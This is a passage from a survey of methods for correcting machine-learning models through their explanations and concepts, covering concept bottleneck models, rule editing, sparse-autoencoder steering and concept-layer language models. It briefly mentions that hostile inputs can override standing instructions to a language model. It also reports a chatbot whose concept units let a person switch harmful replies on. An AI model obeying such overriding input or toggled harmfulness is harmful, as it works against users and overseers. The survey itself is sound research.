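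Recent work tries to reduce the work of marking regions by hand. *AIM* (2025) calls annotations such as boxes and attention maps expensive and imperfect, and trains networks to find sparse relevant regions without them. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) corrects image networks through their attribution maps and expects models trained on both images and language to replace hand-drawn masks. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) follows earlier work in correcting a network with new cases. However, if software draws the mask, nobody has checked that the marked region is irrelevant, and software trained on similar pictures may have learned the same shortcut as the network.

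### Perfect masks at no cost

In the decoy experiments, the masks are exact because the researchers placed the squares themselves. At ten seconds per image, a person would need 167 hours to mark the 60,000 training images of the clothing data. The few dozen masks that the gradient penalty needed on digits would take minutes, but the shortcut in these experiments is the same in every image and has a clear outline. Salary and district in the bank's records cannot be separated as cleanly, since each contains information about the other.

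More importantly, most of these experiments don't use the explanation to find the fault. The program supplies the mask of the square whether or not an explainer has highlighted it. The experiments show that networks can learn from a correct mask, but not that people could produce one by looking at explanations. In CAIPI's interactive tests the corrections did respond to LIME's output, but Teso and Kersting assumed that the user would catch every wrongly highlighted input. Experiments with real people are needed to show how good their corrections are.

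Real users would also find it hard to tell whether a correction had worked. When Teso and Kersting added altered copies in their test on clothing, accuracy on the training images fell from 98% to between 92% and 94%, while accuracy on the test images rose sharply. A bank usually has only past records, which still contain the shortcut, so its reports would show a drop in accuracy after a good correction. A clerk might well undo the correction as a result.

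### Corrections to training examples

A wrong label calls for a different correction. CINCER lets a clerk relabel a suspicious new record or the earlier records that made it look suspicious, which may be wrong themselves. According to *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning*, it finds those earlier records with influence functions, which RBR also uses. These estimates are sensitive to noise in the data, including the wrong labels that CINCER is meant to find. If the estimates are poor, the clerk checks harmless records and the faulty ones remain.

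### Editing rules

Rules let a person correct many cases at once, but even a short rule list can react to an edit in a way that its editor did not intend. Suppose a bank applies the first rule that fits:

1. If debts are above 15,000 and the applicant lives in the high-default district, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if she has held her job for two years or more, approve.
3. Otherwise, refuse.

A clerk who objects to the postcode may delete the district condition from Rule 1. Removing a condition makes a rule apply to more people, so Rule 1 then refuses everyone with debts above 15,000, including people outside the district with steady jobs whom the bank used to approve. The applicant from the district, who owes 20,000, is still refused. The clerk would have to delete the whole rule for her to get her loan, but then debts would no longer count against anyone. The clerk can at least foresee these effects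 by reading three lines.

For a black box, users can edit only rules that approximate the model. Daly and colleagues, as summarised in the overview, leave the model unchanged and store the edits in an overlay that translates between each old rule and the new one. Suppose the rules indicate that the network rejects applicants under 30, and an expert lowers the limit to 26. When a 27-year-old applies, the overlay can change her age to just over 30 in the network's input and use the resulting output. The network still uses her salary and debts, so the rules don't have to describe everything it does.

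The overlay changes how the system treats a case but doesn't fix the network itself. According to the overview, results get worse when the desired behaviour differs too much from that of the underlying model. This is expected, because the overlay can only reuse outputs that the network would give for some applicant. If the network rejects nearly everyone without a permanent contract, changing a freelancer's age won't help. The edit also depends on how well the rules approximate the network. If they describe it wrongly, the expert may correct a limit that the network never applied.

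FROTE, by Alkan and colleagues, builds the edited rules into the model itself by adding artificial training cases that follow the rules and resemble the existing data. The overview reports that this works even when the edits differ considerably from the model's earlier behaviour. However, the bank has to retrain the model, with no guarantee that the new one will follow the rule. Suppose an expert wants the bank to approve everyone with a steady job and low debts, and 25 of the 40 such applicants in the records were refused. Adding 100 artificial approvals raises the approved share from 38% to 82%, but if the old refusals stay in the data, the model may still learn to refuse some of these people.

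Experts can also contradict one another. If one wants to approve everyone with a steady job and another wants to refuse everyone with high debts, both rules apply to an applicant who has both, and somebody has to decide which rule prevails before FROTE can generate her label. Most rule-based methods also work only with the original inputs. If a bank's network reads scanned statements, those inputs are pixels, so experts can't write rules about jobs or debts unless another part of the model supplies those concepts.

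## Simulated experiments: correcting the concepts a model predicts

A concept bottleneck model supplies the concepts that such rules need, "steady job" and "high debt", and a person can also overwrite each of them for a single case. Researchers have tested such corrections mostly by simulation. They take test cases with stored concept values and replace the model's predicted values with the stored ones, adding one concept or group of related concepts at a time. After each step, they measure the accuracy of the final prediction. These measurements form an intervention curve, which should rise as more concepts are corrected.

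### The first curves

Koh and colleagues replaced the predicted values of the ten clinical concepts in their knee x-ray task with the true values, in a fixed order chosen using separate validation data. Correcting two concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3. The independent model was slightly worse than the sequential and joint models before any correction, but it was the best of the three once all ten values were true, as one would expect because its head had learned from true values.

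Replacing predicted concepts with their true values made a joint model with a very low weight on concept error (λ = 0.01) slightly less accurate. Corrections helped less when Koh and colleagues replaced their head, a small three-layer network, with a linear one, although both versions had been about equally accurate beforehand. The researchers could not explain this. Leakage from joint training can't be the whole reason, because the effect also appeared in independent models, whose heads are trained only on true concept values. A linear head is easier for a person to read, so readability and correctability may conflict here.

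On bird photographs, each simulated question returned a whole group of attributes, such as all those describing wing colour. The program asked about groups in random order and only about parts visible in the photograph. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after several groups were corrected, because many questions were irrelevant to the bird shown. The joint model responded better to corrections when its head received probabilities, which a person can set directly to 0 or 1. However, this version misidentified 22.4% of birds before correction, compared with 19.9% for the usual version.

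### Robots with a known rule

Real datasets make it hard to tell why a curve rises or falls, so Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built an artificial task in which models sort pictures of cartoon robots into two types. The researchers wrote the rule linking body parts to types, so they knew which concepts mattered. An ordinary network classified 88% of the robots correctly. The table shows the accuracy of a concept bottleneck model with five different concept sets. The last two columns show its accuracy when the stored values are replaced with answers from a simulated expert, who is right 80% of the time on every concept, or from a language model that looks at the picture.

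| Concept set | No correction | One concept at most | All concepts | All, by the expert | All, by the language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule's own concepts | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| Concepts annotators would list | 77.6% | 83.5% | 85.7% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| The same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 60.8% | 53.6% | 52.3% | 53.3% |
| Concepts from a language model | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 41.1% |
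| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 71.1% | 68.4% | 58.7% | 49.9% |

With the rule's own concepts, the corrected model beat the ordinary network by about four points. With the annotators' list, it stayed about two points behind even when every concept was correct. The training pictures contained only six of the ten foot shapes, so the list had no entry for the other four. Robots with unseen feet made up 40% of the test set, and the fully corrected model classified 77% of them correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. Three newer designs that also pass unnamed image information to the head did not beat the ordinary network with this list either. One of them had encoded the unseen foot shapes, but in a form that a head trained on the familiar ones could not use.

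In the bottom three rows, where software chose or labelled the concepts, corrections made the model worse. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues entered the model's own answers, rounded to yes or no. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, even though this corrected nothing. The models had relied on information hidden in the exact graded values, like the 0.70 that marked a borrower without property, and rounding destroyed it. They saw the same drop on two real datasets. A designer who saves money by generating concept labels automatically may therefore lose the ability to correct the concepts.

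### Choosing what to ask

A person has time to check only a few concepts, so the order matters. Suppose the bank's head computes

score = 1 + 3 × (steady job) − 3 × (high debt) + 0.1 × (owns a car)

and the network's probabilities for an applicant are 0.55, 0.98 and 0.5. Her score is −0.24, a refusal. The car is the most uncertain concept, but either answer moves the score by only 0.05. The debt has a large weight, but the network is almost certain about it. The job is both uncertain and influential, since a yes raises the score to 1.11 and a no lowers it to −1.89. A good policy would ask about the job.

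*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes this combination of uncertainty and influence, and reports accuracy gains of 5–10% over competing methods with only five questions per case. Skirzyński and colleagues also choose the concepts most likely to change the prediction. In the first row of their table, asking about at most one concept gained 7.3 of the 7.5 points available from correcting every concept.

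Asking a person to verify more concepts can add more work than it saves. In a second task, Skirzyński and colleagues had models check computer-generated images of Sudoku boards, with one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks. Each model had to be right on 99% of the boards it decided and could leave the others to a person. Instead of checking the whole board, the person could verify selected concepts and let the model try again. They defined the work saved as the share of boards the model decides minus the average share of concepts the person has to verify.

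On low-resolution images, the concept bottleneck model decided 58.8% of boards without help, 70.6% with up to three checks on each deferred board, and 88.5% with all 27 checks. But the work saved was 66.6% with either three or 27 checks, because the extra checking used up the gain, which an ordinary accuracy curve would not show. On sharper images, checking everything reduced the work saved from 79.8% to 74.5%, compared with no checks.

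### Passing a correction on

In an ordinary bottleneck model, correcting one concept leaves the others as they were, even if the same mistake affected several. Stochastic concept bottleneck models treat the predicted concepts as correlated quantities. When a person enters a value for concept i, the model updates its estimate for every related concept j:

new estimate of j = old estimate of j + (covariance of i and j / variance of i) × (entered value of i − old estimate of i)

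The estimates are unbounded scores that the model later converts into probabilities. Suppose "steady job" has a score of −1 with variance 1, and its covariance with "regular salary payments" is 0.5. If the clerk's yes for "steady job" counts as a score of 2, that one entry also raises the score for salary payments from −0.5 to −0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 1, and its probability from 38% to 73%.

This could help the applicant with the shared bank account, to whom the model wrongly assigned both her partner's salary and her partner's loan. If the model has learned that these two errors occur together, removing the job also lowers the predicted probability of debt, and she may keep her correct approval. But if the loan is really hers, the same update wrongly removes it.

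*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) extended the updates to the residual, the unnamed values that make up for missing concepts. On the bird task with only 22 concepts, the model's accuracy rose from 68.2% to over 90% when all the concepts were correct. A linear classifier given only the 22 true concepts reached 84.9%, so the model was combining the corrections with information from the residual. The main comparison was with a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector. That model did slightly better when all the concepts were corrected, but the new model did better when the program had corrected only a few, which is closer to how people would use it.

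Passing corrections on also caused some errors. On animal photographs, the average quality of the concept predictions fell slightly after the first corrections, then recovered. Marcou and colleagues note that the method has little effect if the model finds no strong correlation between a concept and the residual for a given image.

Uyterlinde and colleagues use their hierarchy of nested cones instead of correlations. Switching off "animal" also switches off "dog" and every other concept inside the animal cone. This avoids contradictions and lets a person remove a whole branch in one step. The person also depends on the learned hierarchy, because any concept the model has put in the wrong branch is switched off too.

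### Remembering a correction

Both methods spread a correction within one case, but a memory can also carry it to later cases. In *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2023) store the cases a model got wrong, along with people's corrections. If the network's internal representation of a new case is similar to that of a stored one, the software can reapply the old correction or ask a person to check. In the loan example, a clerk who had changed "steady job" to yes for one applicant would not have to do it again for another applicant with similar statements.

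But the neighbour might really be unemployed, and the software would then enter a false value. The approach depends on whether the network places cases close together because they share an error or merely because they look alike. It also leaves the network unchanged, so the correction works only while the memory is attached.

### Training with corrections in view

A head trained only on predicted concept values may respond badly to true ones. A simple remedy is to include some true values in training. Marcou and colleagues replaced a random 25% of the concepts with their true values while training their concept embedding models. *Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Collins and colleagues, 2023) presents IntCEM, which trains on simulated sequences of corrections while learning which concept to ask about next. The paper reports that IntCEM makes better use of corrections than earlier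 concept models, though it needs an extra component to choose the questions.

Marcou and colleagues also use a version of Espinosa Zarlenga's training term for fully corrected predictions. To test how much it matters, they gave their bird model 500 unnamed values instead of 20. Without the term, correcting the concepts barely changed accuracy, since the head could use the unnamed values instead. With the term, accuracy rose about as steeply as in the model with 20 unnamed values. The concept predictions were similar with and without the term, so a person looking at them could not have told which model's accuracy would improve with corrections.

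This term covers only the state in which every concept is correct, but a clerk will usually stop earlier. Verghese and colleagues add a penalty for the steps in between, based on their condition that one more true value should never increase the average error. For each batch of training cases, the software

1. draws at random how many concepts have already been corrected, from none to all but one;
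2. shuffles the concepts, takes that many as the corrected set S and takes the next one as concept i;
3. computes the loss for each case with the true values of S, and again with the true value of i as well;
4. counts any increase in the loss as a penalty and ignores any decrease.

It repeats this for several draws and averages the penalties:

monotonic loss = average of max(0, loss with S and i corrected − loss with S corrected)

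Training then minimises

label loss + λ₁ × concept loss + λ₂ × label loss with all concepts corrected + λ₃ × monotonic loss

Verghese and colleagues let the monotonic loss change the head and the residual, but not the named concept predictions. Otherwise, the network could reduce the penalty by making those predictions less accurate.

The applicant with the shared account illustrates the penalty. The two-concept head, 1 + 3 × (steady job) − 3 × (high debt), gives her a score of 1 before any correction, and approval is the right decision. If the loss is log(1 + e^(−score)), it starts at 0.31.

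| Order of corrections | Scores | Losses | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job, then debt | 1, −2, 1 | 0.31, 2.13, 0.31 | 1.81 |
| Debt, then job | 1, 4, 1 | 0.31, 0.02, 0.31 | 0.30 |

The training term also penalizes the second order, even though the decision is correct throughout, because the last correction lowers the model's confidence. The term is therefore stricter than the original condition, which concerns only averages over all cases. This head can't avoid the first penalty without giving the wrong decision for people who really have high debt and no steady job, because their concept values are identical to hers halfway through the correction. A hybrid model could use its unnamed values to tell her apart from them.

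Verghese and colleagues tested the method on bird data. They drew 80 different sets of 50 concepts, trained hybrid models on each, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. When the models were trained with only the term for full correction, correcting every concept reduced the average loss, but 91.2% of the orders at some point made the model perform worse than it did with no corrections. Adding the monotonic loss reduced this to 51.4%. The largest increase in loss during correction, averaged over the models, fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy before corrections hardly changed. It was 78.2% with the full-correction term alone, 78.1% with both terms and 77.9% with neither.

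Half of the orders still contain a harmful state, but the remaining harm is small. These results are averages over all test images, so a correction may still change the prediction for an individual bird from right to wrong. Concept predictions were also somewhat less accurate than in a model with neither term. The training uses random orders, while people and questioning policies choose concepts by their estimated importance. Verghese and colleagues leave the effect of this difference to future work.

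### Repairs that outlast the case

Even a model that responds well to corrections will repeat its mistake on the next case. If the concept itself is a bad reason for the prediction, a person can remove it, but the model may recover the same information from other concepts. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2026), Enouen and Galhotra guide the retraining by using the removed concept's values to identify which training cases contain the shortcut, so nobody has to label those cases by hand.

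In the bank's records from the previous section, 90 of the 100 borrowers inside the high-default district defaulted, as did 10 of the 100 outside it. If the clerk removes the district concept, the software can still use it to sort borrowers into four groups, by whether they defaulted and whether they were inside the district. Giving each group the same total weight during retraining makes the weighted default rate 50% in both places, so the district no longer helps the model predict default. How well this repair works depends on how accurately the concept predictions assign borrowers to the groups.

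A person can also edit the head. Skirzyński and colleagues tested an edit that a careful expert might well make. Their models detected the robots' knees no better than chance, and both types of robot can have knees, so the researchers required the weight on knees not to be negative, and training then set it to zero. Before any corrections, the edited model was more accurate than the original, so an ordinary accuracy check would favour it.

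But the true rule did use knees, and knees were also the concept that most often needed correction. Correcting every concept raised the edited model's accuracy by only 1 to 2 points but the original model's by about 8, so the original ended up more accurate. The most useful correction a person can supply may be for a concept that the network predicts too badly to use on its own. Before deleting a weight, the bank should test the model with and without corrections.

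Some concept-based models have no list of named concepts. A part-prototype network compares patches of an image with patches stored from training images, called prototypes, and explains a prediction by showing the prototypes that match. If one of them shows the sky behind a bird, the network has learned a shortcut. In ProtoPDebug, from *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli and colleagues, 2022), the user clicks that prototype to reject it, and further training penalises the network for using prototypes that resemble it. The user can also mark good prototypes to keep. One click can replace masks on many images, because all of them match the same prototype.

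Clicking on a region cannot help if the relevant and misleading features occupy the same pixels. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021) introduces pictures of geometric objects with this problem. Suppose a class requires a large cube and a large cylinder, and every large cube in the training images for that class is grey. A network may then learn to identify the class by the colour grey. Masking the cube would hide its shape as well as its colour, and training the network to focus on the cube would still let it use the colour.

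The model turns the picture into a table of objects with entries for shape, size, colour and material, and then predicts from the table. The user can give logical feedback, such as "grey is not a reason for this class", and training then penalises reliance on the colour entry. This is the "right for the right reasons" method applied to concepts instead of pixels. It improved accuracy on test images with other colours, where feedback on pixels had hardly any effect. However, users can give this feedback only if the table has an entry for colour.

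### Editing a black box from within

These corrections rely on a layer of concepts, but an ordinary network may also contain concepts that another method can find and change. The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict a concept from the network's hidden activations, the numbers passed between its layers. Koh and colleagues found that such probes got 9% of bird attributes wrong, compared with 3% for a trained bottleneck. They also objected that a probe doesn't show how to change one concept without changing others.

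Marcinkevičs, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, offer a procedure for making the change. They first train a probe q on cases with concept labels. When a user disagrees with what the probe reads, the software searches for a new activation z′ that satisfies the user while staying close to the original activation z. It minimises

λ × disagreement between q(z′) and the user's values + distance between z′ and z

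and sends z′ through the remaining layers to obtain a new prediction.

Suppose the bank's network has two hidden numbers, a = −1 and b = 0, and the probe reads "steady job" from their sum, where a positive sum means yes. The clerk corrects the concept to yes, so the software aims for a sum of 1. The smallest change that does this raises each number by 1, giving a = 0 and b = 1. If the remaining layers compute a + b, the applicant's score rises from −1 to 1 and the bank approves her. If they compute a − b, the score stays at −1 and the correction has no effect, however accurately the probe reads the concept.

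Fine-tuning addresses this problem. Marcinkevičs and colleagues train a network further to increase its intervenability, which they define as the average reduction in prediction error when the software edits activations to match the true concepts. In their tests on chest x-rays, the fine-tuned networks responded better to corrections than concept bottleneck models did. Such a network resembles a hybrid concept model, since both respond to named concepts and use unnamed information. The bank would still need concept labels for some of its cases, and each correction would still apply to only one applicant.

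Xiong, Dong and colleagues aim to make a lasting change to the network in *Intervening in Black Box*. Their software first finds classes that the network often confuses, such as two kinds of flower. It then trains a linear model that uses concepts written by a language model to match the network's predictions for those classes. It uses validation images to find the concepts that most often lower the score of the right class or raise the score of a wrong one, and sets their weights to zero. Finally, it trains the original network to match the edited concept model on the confused classes while keeping its old predictions for the other classes.

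On small pictures of ten kinds of object, one network's accuracy rose from 80.9% to 83.6%, the largest gain in the paper. The average gain was about one percentage point. As a control, Xiong and colleagues also removed random concepts. Over the six comparisons they report, this raised accuracy by about 0.3 points on average, compared with about 0.7 for removing the concepts they selected, so over 40% of the improvement did not depend on finding the harmful concepts.

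The concept names are also doubtful. In one example, the method corrected a confusion between sword lily and bougainvillea by removing "prominent spadix in the center of the flower". A spadix is the fleshy spike of an arum, and neither flower has one. The network may have used something near the centre of the flower, but a person looking for a spadix would not have found the fault. The method does not rely on a person to find it, because software selects the concepts.

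### Editing a caption

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir et al., 2026) replaces the list of concepts with ordinary text. A multimodal model writes several captions for each image. Software deletes the names of classes and wider categories from the captions, and a separate text classifier predicts the class using only the remaining text. A person can therefore correct the model by rewriting a phrase in a caption, even if no designer put that phrase on a list.

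The developers call this design free of leakage because training the classifier cannot influence the captions. This removes one source of leakage, but the caption writer may still recognise a species and describe its typical plumage instead of what is visible. Deleting the species name from the caption would not remove such details.

Cagliyan and colleagues tested corrections on the 20 classes that the classifier most often got wrong in each of three datasets. For each image, they added the phrase most strongly associated with its true class to every caption and ran the classifier again. Accuracy rose from 60.6% to 72.8% on flowers, from 62.3% to 75.2% on everyday objects and from 41.7% to 55.5% on birds.

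The program needs the correct class to choose the phrase, and it adds the phrase whether or not the feature is visible in the image. The classifier had already learned to associate that phrase with that class, so the result shows that the classifier reacts to edited text, but not that a person unsure of the species would know which edit to make. A useful control would add the top phrase of a wrong class. If that changed correct predictions just as easily, the gains would come more from hints about the label than from better descriptions.

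### Where the stored answers come from

Tests on the standard bird dataset have a milder form of this problem. Marcou and colleagues found that its 112 stored concept values identify the species with 100% accuracy without the photograph. These values are set by majority vote within each species, so each correction also reveals part of the answer. Eight yes-or-no values have 256 possible combinations, which is enough in principle to distinguish 200 species. An accuracy curve that approaches 100% on these data is therefore weak evidence about how well a person and a model work together. Skirzyński and colleagues found that 72 of the 123 papers they reviewed used this dataset.

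The knee x-rays are more realistic because patients with the same grade can have different findings. But radiologists assign the grade from those findings, so a person who can supply them all could probably grade the knee herself. Koh and colleagues think corrections are mainly useful in tasks where the concepts are easier to judge than the label, as when someone can see the colour of a wing but can't name the bird. To show that corrections save work, a test would have to compare how long people take to judge the concepts with how long they take to give the label.

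People also make mistakes. In the robot task with the rule's own concepts, the simulated expert raised accuracy from 84.5% to 88.6% when answering at most one question, but only to 86.0% when answering all of them. Someone who is right 80% of the time can correct a detector that guesses, but makes the output worse if the detector is right 95% of the time. The result also depends on which answers are wrong. The language model was also right about 80% of the time, yet its answers recovered only 11% of the gain from perfect answers, compared with 42% for the expert's. Its errors were concentrated on the knees, where a correct answer mattered most. When the researchers swapped the two sets of answers for the knees alone, the gains swapped too.

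At low resolution, the knees can become invisible to people as well as to detectors. The simulated expert was still right about them 80% of the time, because the researchers had set the same accuracy for every concept.

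## Steering and correction experiments on language models

A person who corrects an image classifier through its concepts can change only the concepts its designers listed. A language model, a network that writes text by repeatedly predicting tokens (words or pieces of words), usually has no such list. Although the model is opaque, anyone can try to correct it by typing a sentence, which is the easiest form of correction.

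Suppose the bank has a language model read an applicant's statements and write a decision, and the clerk suspects that the address led to a refusal. She can tell the model to disregard the address. A technician could instead search the trained network for a representation of "high-default district" and weaken it. Or the bank could buy a language model with a built-in layer of named concepts and set that concept to zero.

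### Instructions in plain words

The clerk's instruction becomes part of the input from which the model predicts its next tokens, and the network's weights stay the same. The correction needs no training and takes effect in the next answer, but it lasts only while the instruction stays in the input. The bank can make it permanent by putting the instruction in front of every application.

Nguyen (2026) objects in *Steering Interpretable Language Models* that hostile inputs can override such standing instructions, and that a prompt doesn't show which internal mechanism produced the result. Nguyen works for Guide Labs, which builds a rival kind of model, but the second objection matters for any correction. If the model now approves the applicant, it may have stopped using her address, or the complaint itself may have made approval more likely.

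### Finding a feature and turning it up

For every token, each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state. A single number rarely stands for one idea, because the network packs more ideas into the list than the list has numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that tries to unpack them. Its encoder turns the hidden state x into a much longer list of feature activations, and its decoder uses these to build an approximation x̂ of the original. Training minimises

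‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of features with a nonzero activation)

so the autoencoder has to reproduce the hidden state with few features at a time. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, mainly use autoencoders with about 131,000 features, of which 10 or 11 are active on a typical token.

Training doesn't name the features, so another language model usually examines texts on which a feature is active and writes a short description, such as "baseball". The autoencoder may not have found a feature for everything a person might want to correct.

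Each feature has a direction d, the list of numbers that the decoder adds to the hidden state per unit of activation. To turn a feature up or down, software fixes its activation at a chosen value α, decodes again and adds back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reproduce. The result is

new x = x + (α − current activation) × d

Suppose the hidden state is (2, 1), the direction for "baseball" is (0.6, 0.8) and the feature is inactive. Setting α to 5 changes the hidden state to (5, 5). Setting α to 0 switches off an active feature. The software repeats this for every token, and the later layers use the altered hidden state. The text shifts towards baseball only if those layers respond to that direction.

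### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared such steering with prompting and fine-tuning on two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model, with two and nine billion weights. The models had to answer ordinary instructions while working a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction about the concept, which went before the user's instruction. For fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model further on 72 answers that contained the concept. For steering, they chose the strength that worked best on some instructions and tested it on others.

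A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

which counts as zero if any of the three is zero. An answer that discusses the bridge at length but ignores the question therefore scores nothing. Wu and colleagues also measured how well most of the methods recognise a concept in a text. The table gives averages over both models.

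| Method | Recognising the concept (AUC) | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small module that edits hidden states (LoReFT) | – | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average hidden states with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
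| Autoencoder feature with its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

An answer's lowest nonzero score is 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most about one answer in six succeeded at all with feature steering. The gap between prompting and feature steering was also wider on the larger model. Prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while feature steering stayed near 0.165 on both.

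The probe recognised concepts almost perfectly but was useless for steering. Similarly, using labelled texts to choose features made recognition much better and steering slightly worse. As in the earlier loan network example, the later layers may not use the direction that reveals a concept. Stronger steering didn't solve the problem, because with every method it made the model follow instructions less well.

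AxBench measures whether a method can add a topic, not whether it can remove a bad reason, which is what the bank's clerk wants to do. It also tests one instruction at a time, so it doesn't show how well people can correct a model over several turns of conversation.

### A partial rebuttal in 2026

Wu and colleagues suspected that poor labels were partly to blame, since automatic labelling tends to describe particular words and miss broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen tested this by naming features using data that people had labelled. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag their own questions, and measured the share of each post's tokens on which a feature was active. A feature that was active on many tokens in posts tagged "baseball" and few in other posts was named "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches after removing rare tags and features with little effect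 on the model's output.

With these labels, feature steering on the nine-billion-weight Gemma model came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several forums. Prompting still scored higher, but it had also improved, probably because the new labels were simpler. This makes the comparison with LoRA less impressive, since the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original, harder concepts. Feature steering nearly matched prompting on the judge's rating for the concept alone, so the rest of its deficit must lie mostly in following instructions and writing fluently. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research.

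The order of the search matters too. Jørgensen and Hansen compared many features with many tags and kept the pairs that fitted best, whereas a clerk starts with one particular fault, and the best available feature for it may be poor. Their result shows that some features work well for steering a model, which is useful to a researcher exploring it, but it doesn't show that a person can find a feature that makes the correction she wants.

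The judge also sometimes gave a concept score of zero to texts that clearly matched the label, so both studies may understate how often steering worked.

### Language models with a concept layer

Building concepts into a model from the start removes the need to search for them. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) extends the text classifiers described earlier to models that generate text. The method passes the hidden state of Llama 3, an ordinary language model with eight billion weights, through two parallel layers. One has a unit for each named concept, such as "sport", and the other has unnamed units for everything else that fluent writing requires. A final linear layer combines both to predict the next token.

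In any hybrid concept model, the final layer can end up relying on the unnamed units alone. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues add a small classifier that predicts the concept from those units. They train the classifier to predict well while training the unnamed units to make its predictions uninformative. They discard the classifier after training.

A user steers the model by setting one concept to 100 and the others to zero. Sun and colleagues generated texts this way without a prompt and used another classifier to check whether the texts belonged to the chosen class.

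| Data | Named concepts | Detection, with / without the extra classifier | Successful steering, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 96.4% / 96.8% | 82% / 57% |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 98.6% / 98.3% | 95% / 69% |
| News stories | 4 | 94.4% / 94.2% | 85% / 52% |
| Encyclopaedia entries | 14 | 99.2% / 99.3% | 76% / 21% |

The two versions detect concepts about equally well, so, as with Marcou and colleagues' bird model, detection accuracy doesn't show which one responds to corrections.

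The concepts are the datasets' own labels, so the table shows control over at most 14 topics. Sun and colleagues list an ordinary fine-tuned Llama 3 as having no steerability, but they didn't try the obvious comparison of prompting it for a sports story.

They also built a chatbot with four named units. Two show whether the model judges a request to be harmful, and a person can correct the model's behaviour by setting the other two, which control whether the reply is harmful. The first pair identified harmful requests with 99.96% accuracy, and the replies followed the user's setting of the second pair 91% of the time.

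### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs has built a general-purpose language model with a far longer list of concepts. Its release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026), presents it as the first interpretable model that can trace any token to the input, to human-understandable concepts and to the training data. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Guide Labs, 2026), an annotation model labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text, passage by passage, with about 33,700 concepts. The language model learned to predict these labels, along with about 101,000 unnamed concepts. Guide Labs examined some of the unnamed concepts after training, and *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes one for British spelling and another for broken Unicode characters.

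Before the model chooses a token, it splits the hidden state into a named part, an unnamed part and a remainder. The score for a token is the sum of what each part contributes:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

A concept's contribution to a token's score is its activation times a fixed number that measures how well the concept's direction matches the token. For example, if the concept "tenant–landlord law" has an activation of 0.5 and its match with the possible next word "lawyer" is 4, it adds 2 points to that word's score. If the other parts contribute another 2, the word scores 4, and switching off the concept at this stage lowers the score to exactly 2.

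This arithmetic is exact only for the last step, and the layers that compute the activations are as opaque as in other language models. The remainder is whatever the concepts fail to capture, so the three parts always add up to the original hidden state, and unnamed information can still reach the output. When Guide Labs removed the remainder from a small trial model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, fell from about 36% to 31%, which suggests that the set of 135,000 concepts was incomplete.

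The unnamed part can also overlap with the named one. Training penalises this overlap, but the overlap still rose sharply in the last third of the main training run. Switching off a named concept may therefore leave related information in the unnamed part.

To strengthen a concept, software adds the concept's direction to the hidden states in several layers. Feature steering is nearly the same, but it uses a direction that an autoencoder estimates after training, whereas here the model learned to use the direction during training. Nguyen tested this method on 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. A language model scored each text from 0 to 2 on the concept and, separately, on quality.

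| | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.015 | 1.633 | 0.029 |
| Steering | 0.783 | 1.371 | 0.997 |

Nguyen's 0.997 isn't comparable with the 0.894 for prompting in AxBench. Nguyen used a different judge and no score for following instructions. Nguyen also took the harmonic mean of the average concept score and the average quality score, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages. Suppose one text scores 2 for concept and 0 for quality, and another scores the reverse. AxBench's method would give these texts an average of 0, while Nguyen's would give 1. Nguyen's average concept score of 0.783 is below the 1 that the judge gives for weak or indirect evidence of the concept. Nguyen didn't compare steering with prompting or with autoencoder features.

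A forum post on *Steerling-8B* argues that training a model's activations to match labels can make the model look interpretable even if the named concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. Nguyen's results partly answer this objection, since turning up a concept changed the text. But they don't show that the model normally writes about landlords because of the landlord concept, which a person needs to know when using the list of concepts to diagnose a fault.

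The claim about training data needs a similar qualification. The model retrieves passages that resemble its output, but Guide Labs says in its technical report that this is not a causal account of where the output came from. Guide Labs also reports accuracy within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that took 2 to 16 times as much computation to train. The report includes no independent test of these figures.

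### Written reasoning as an explanation

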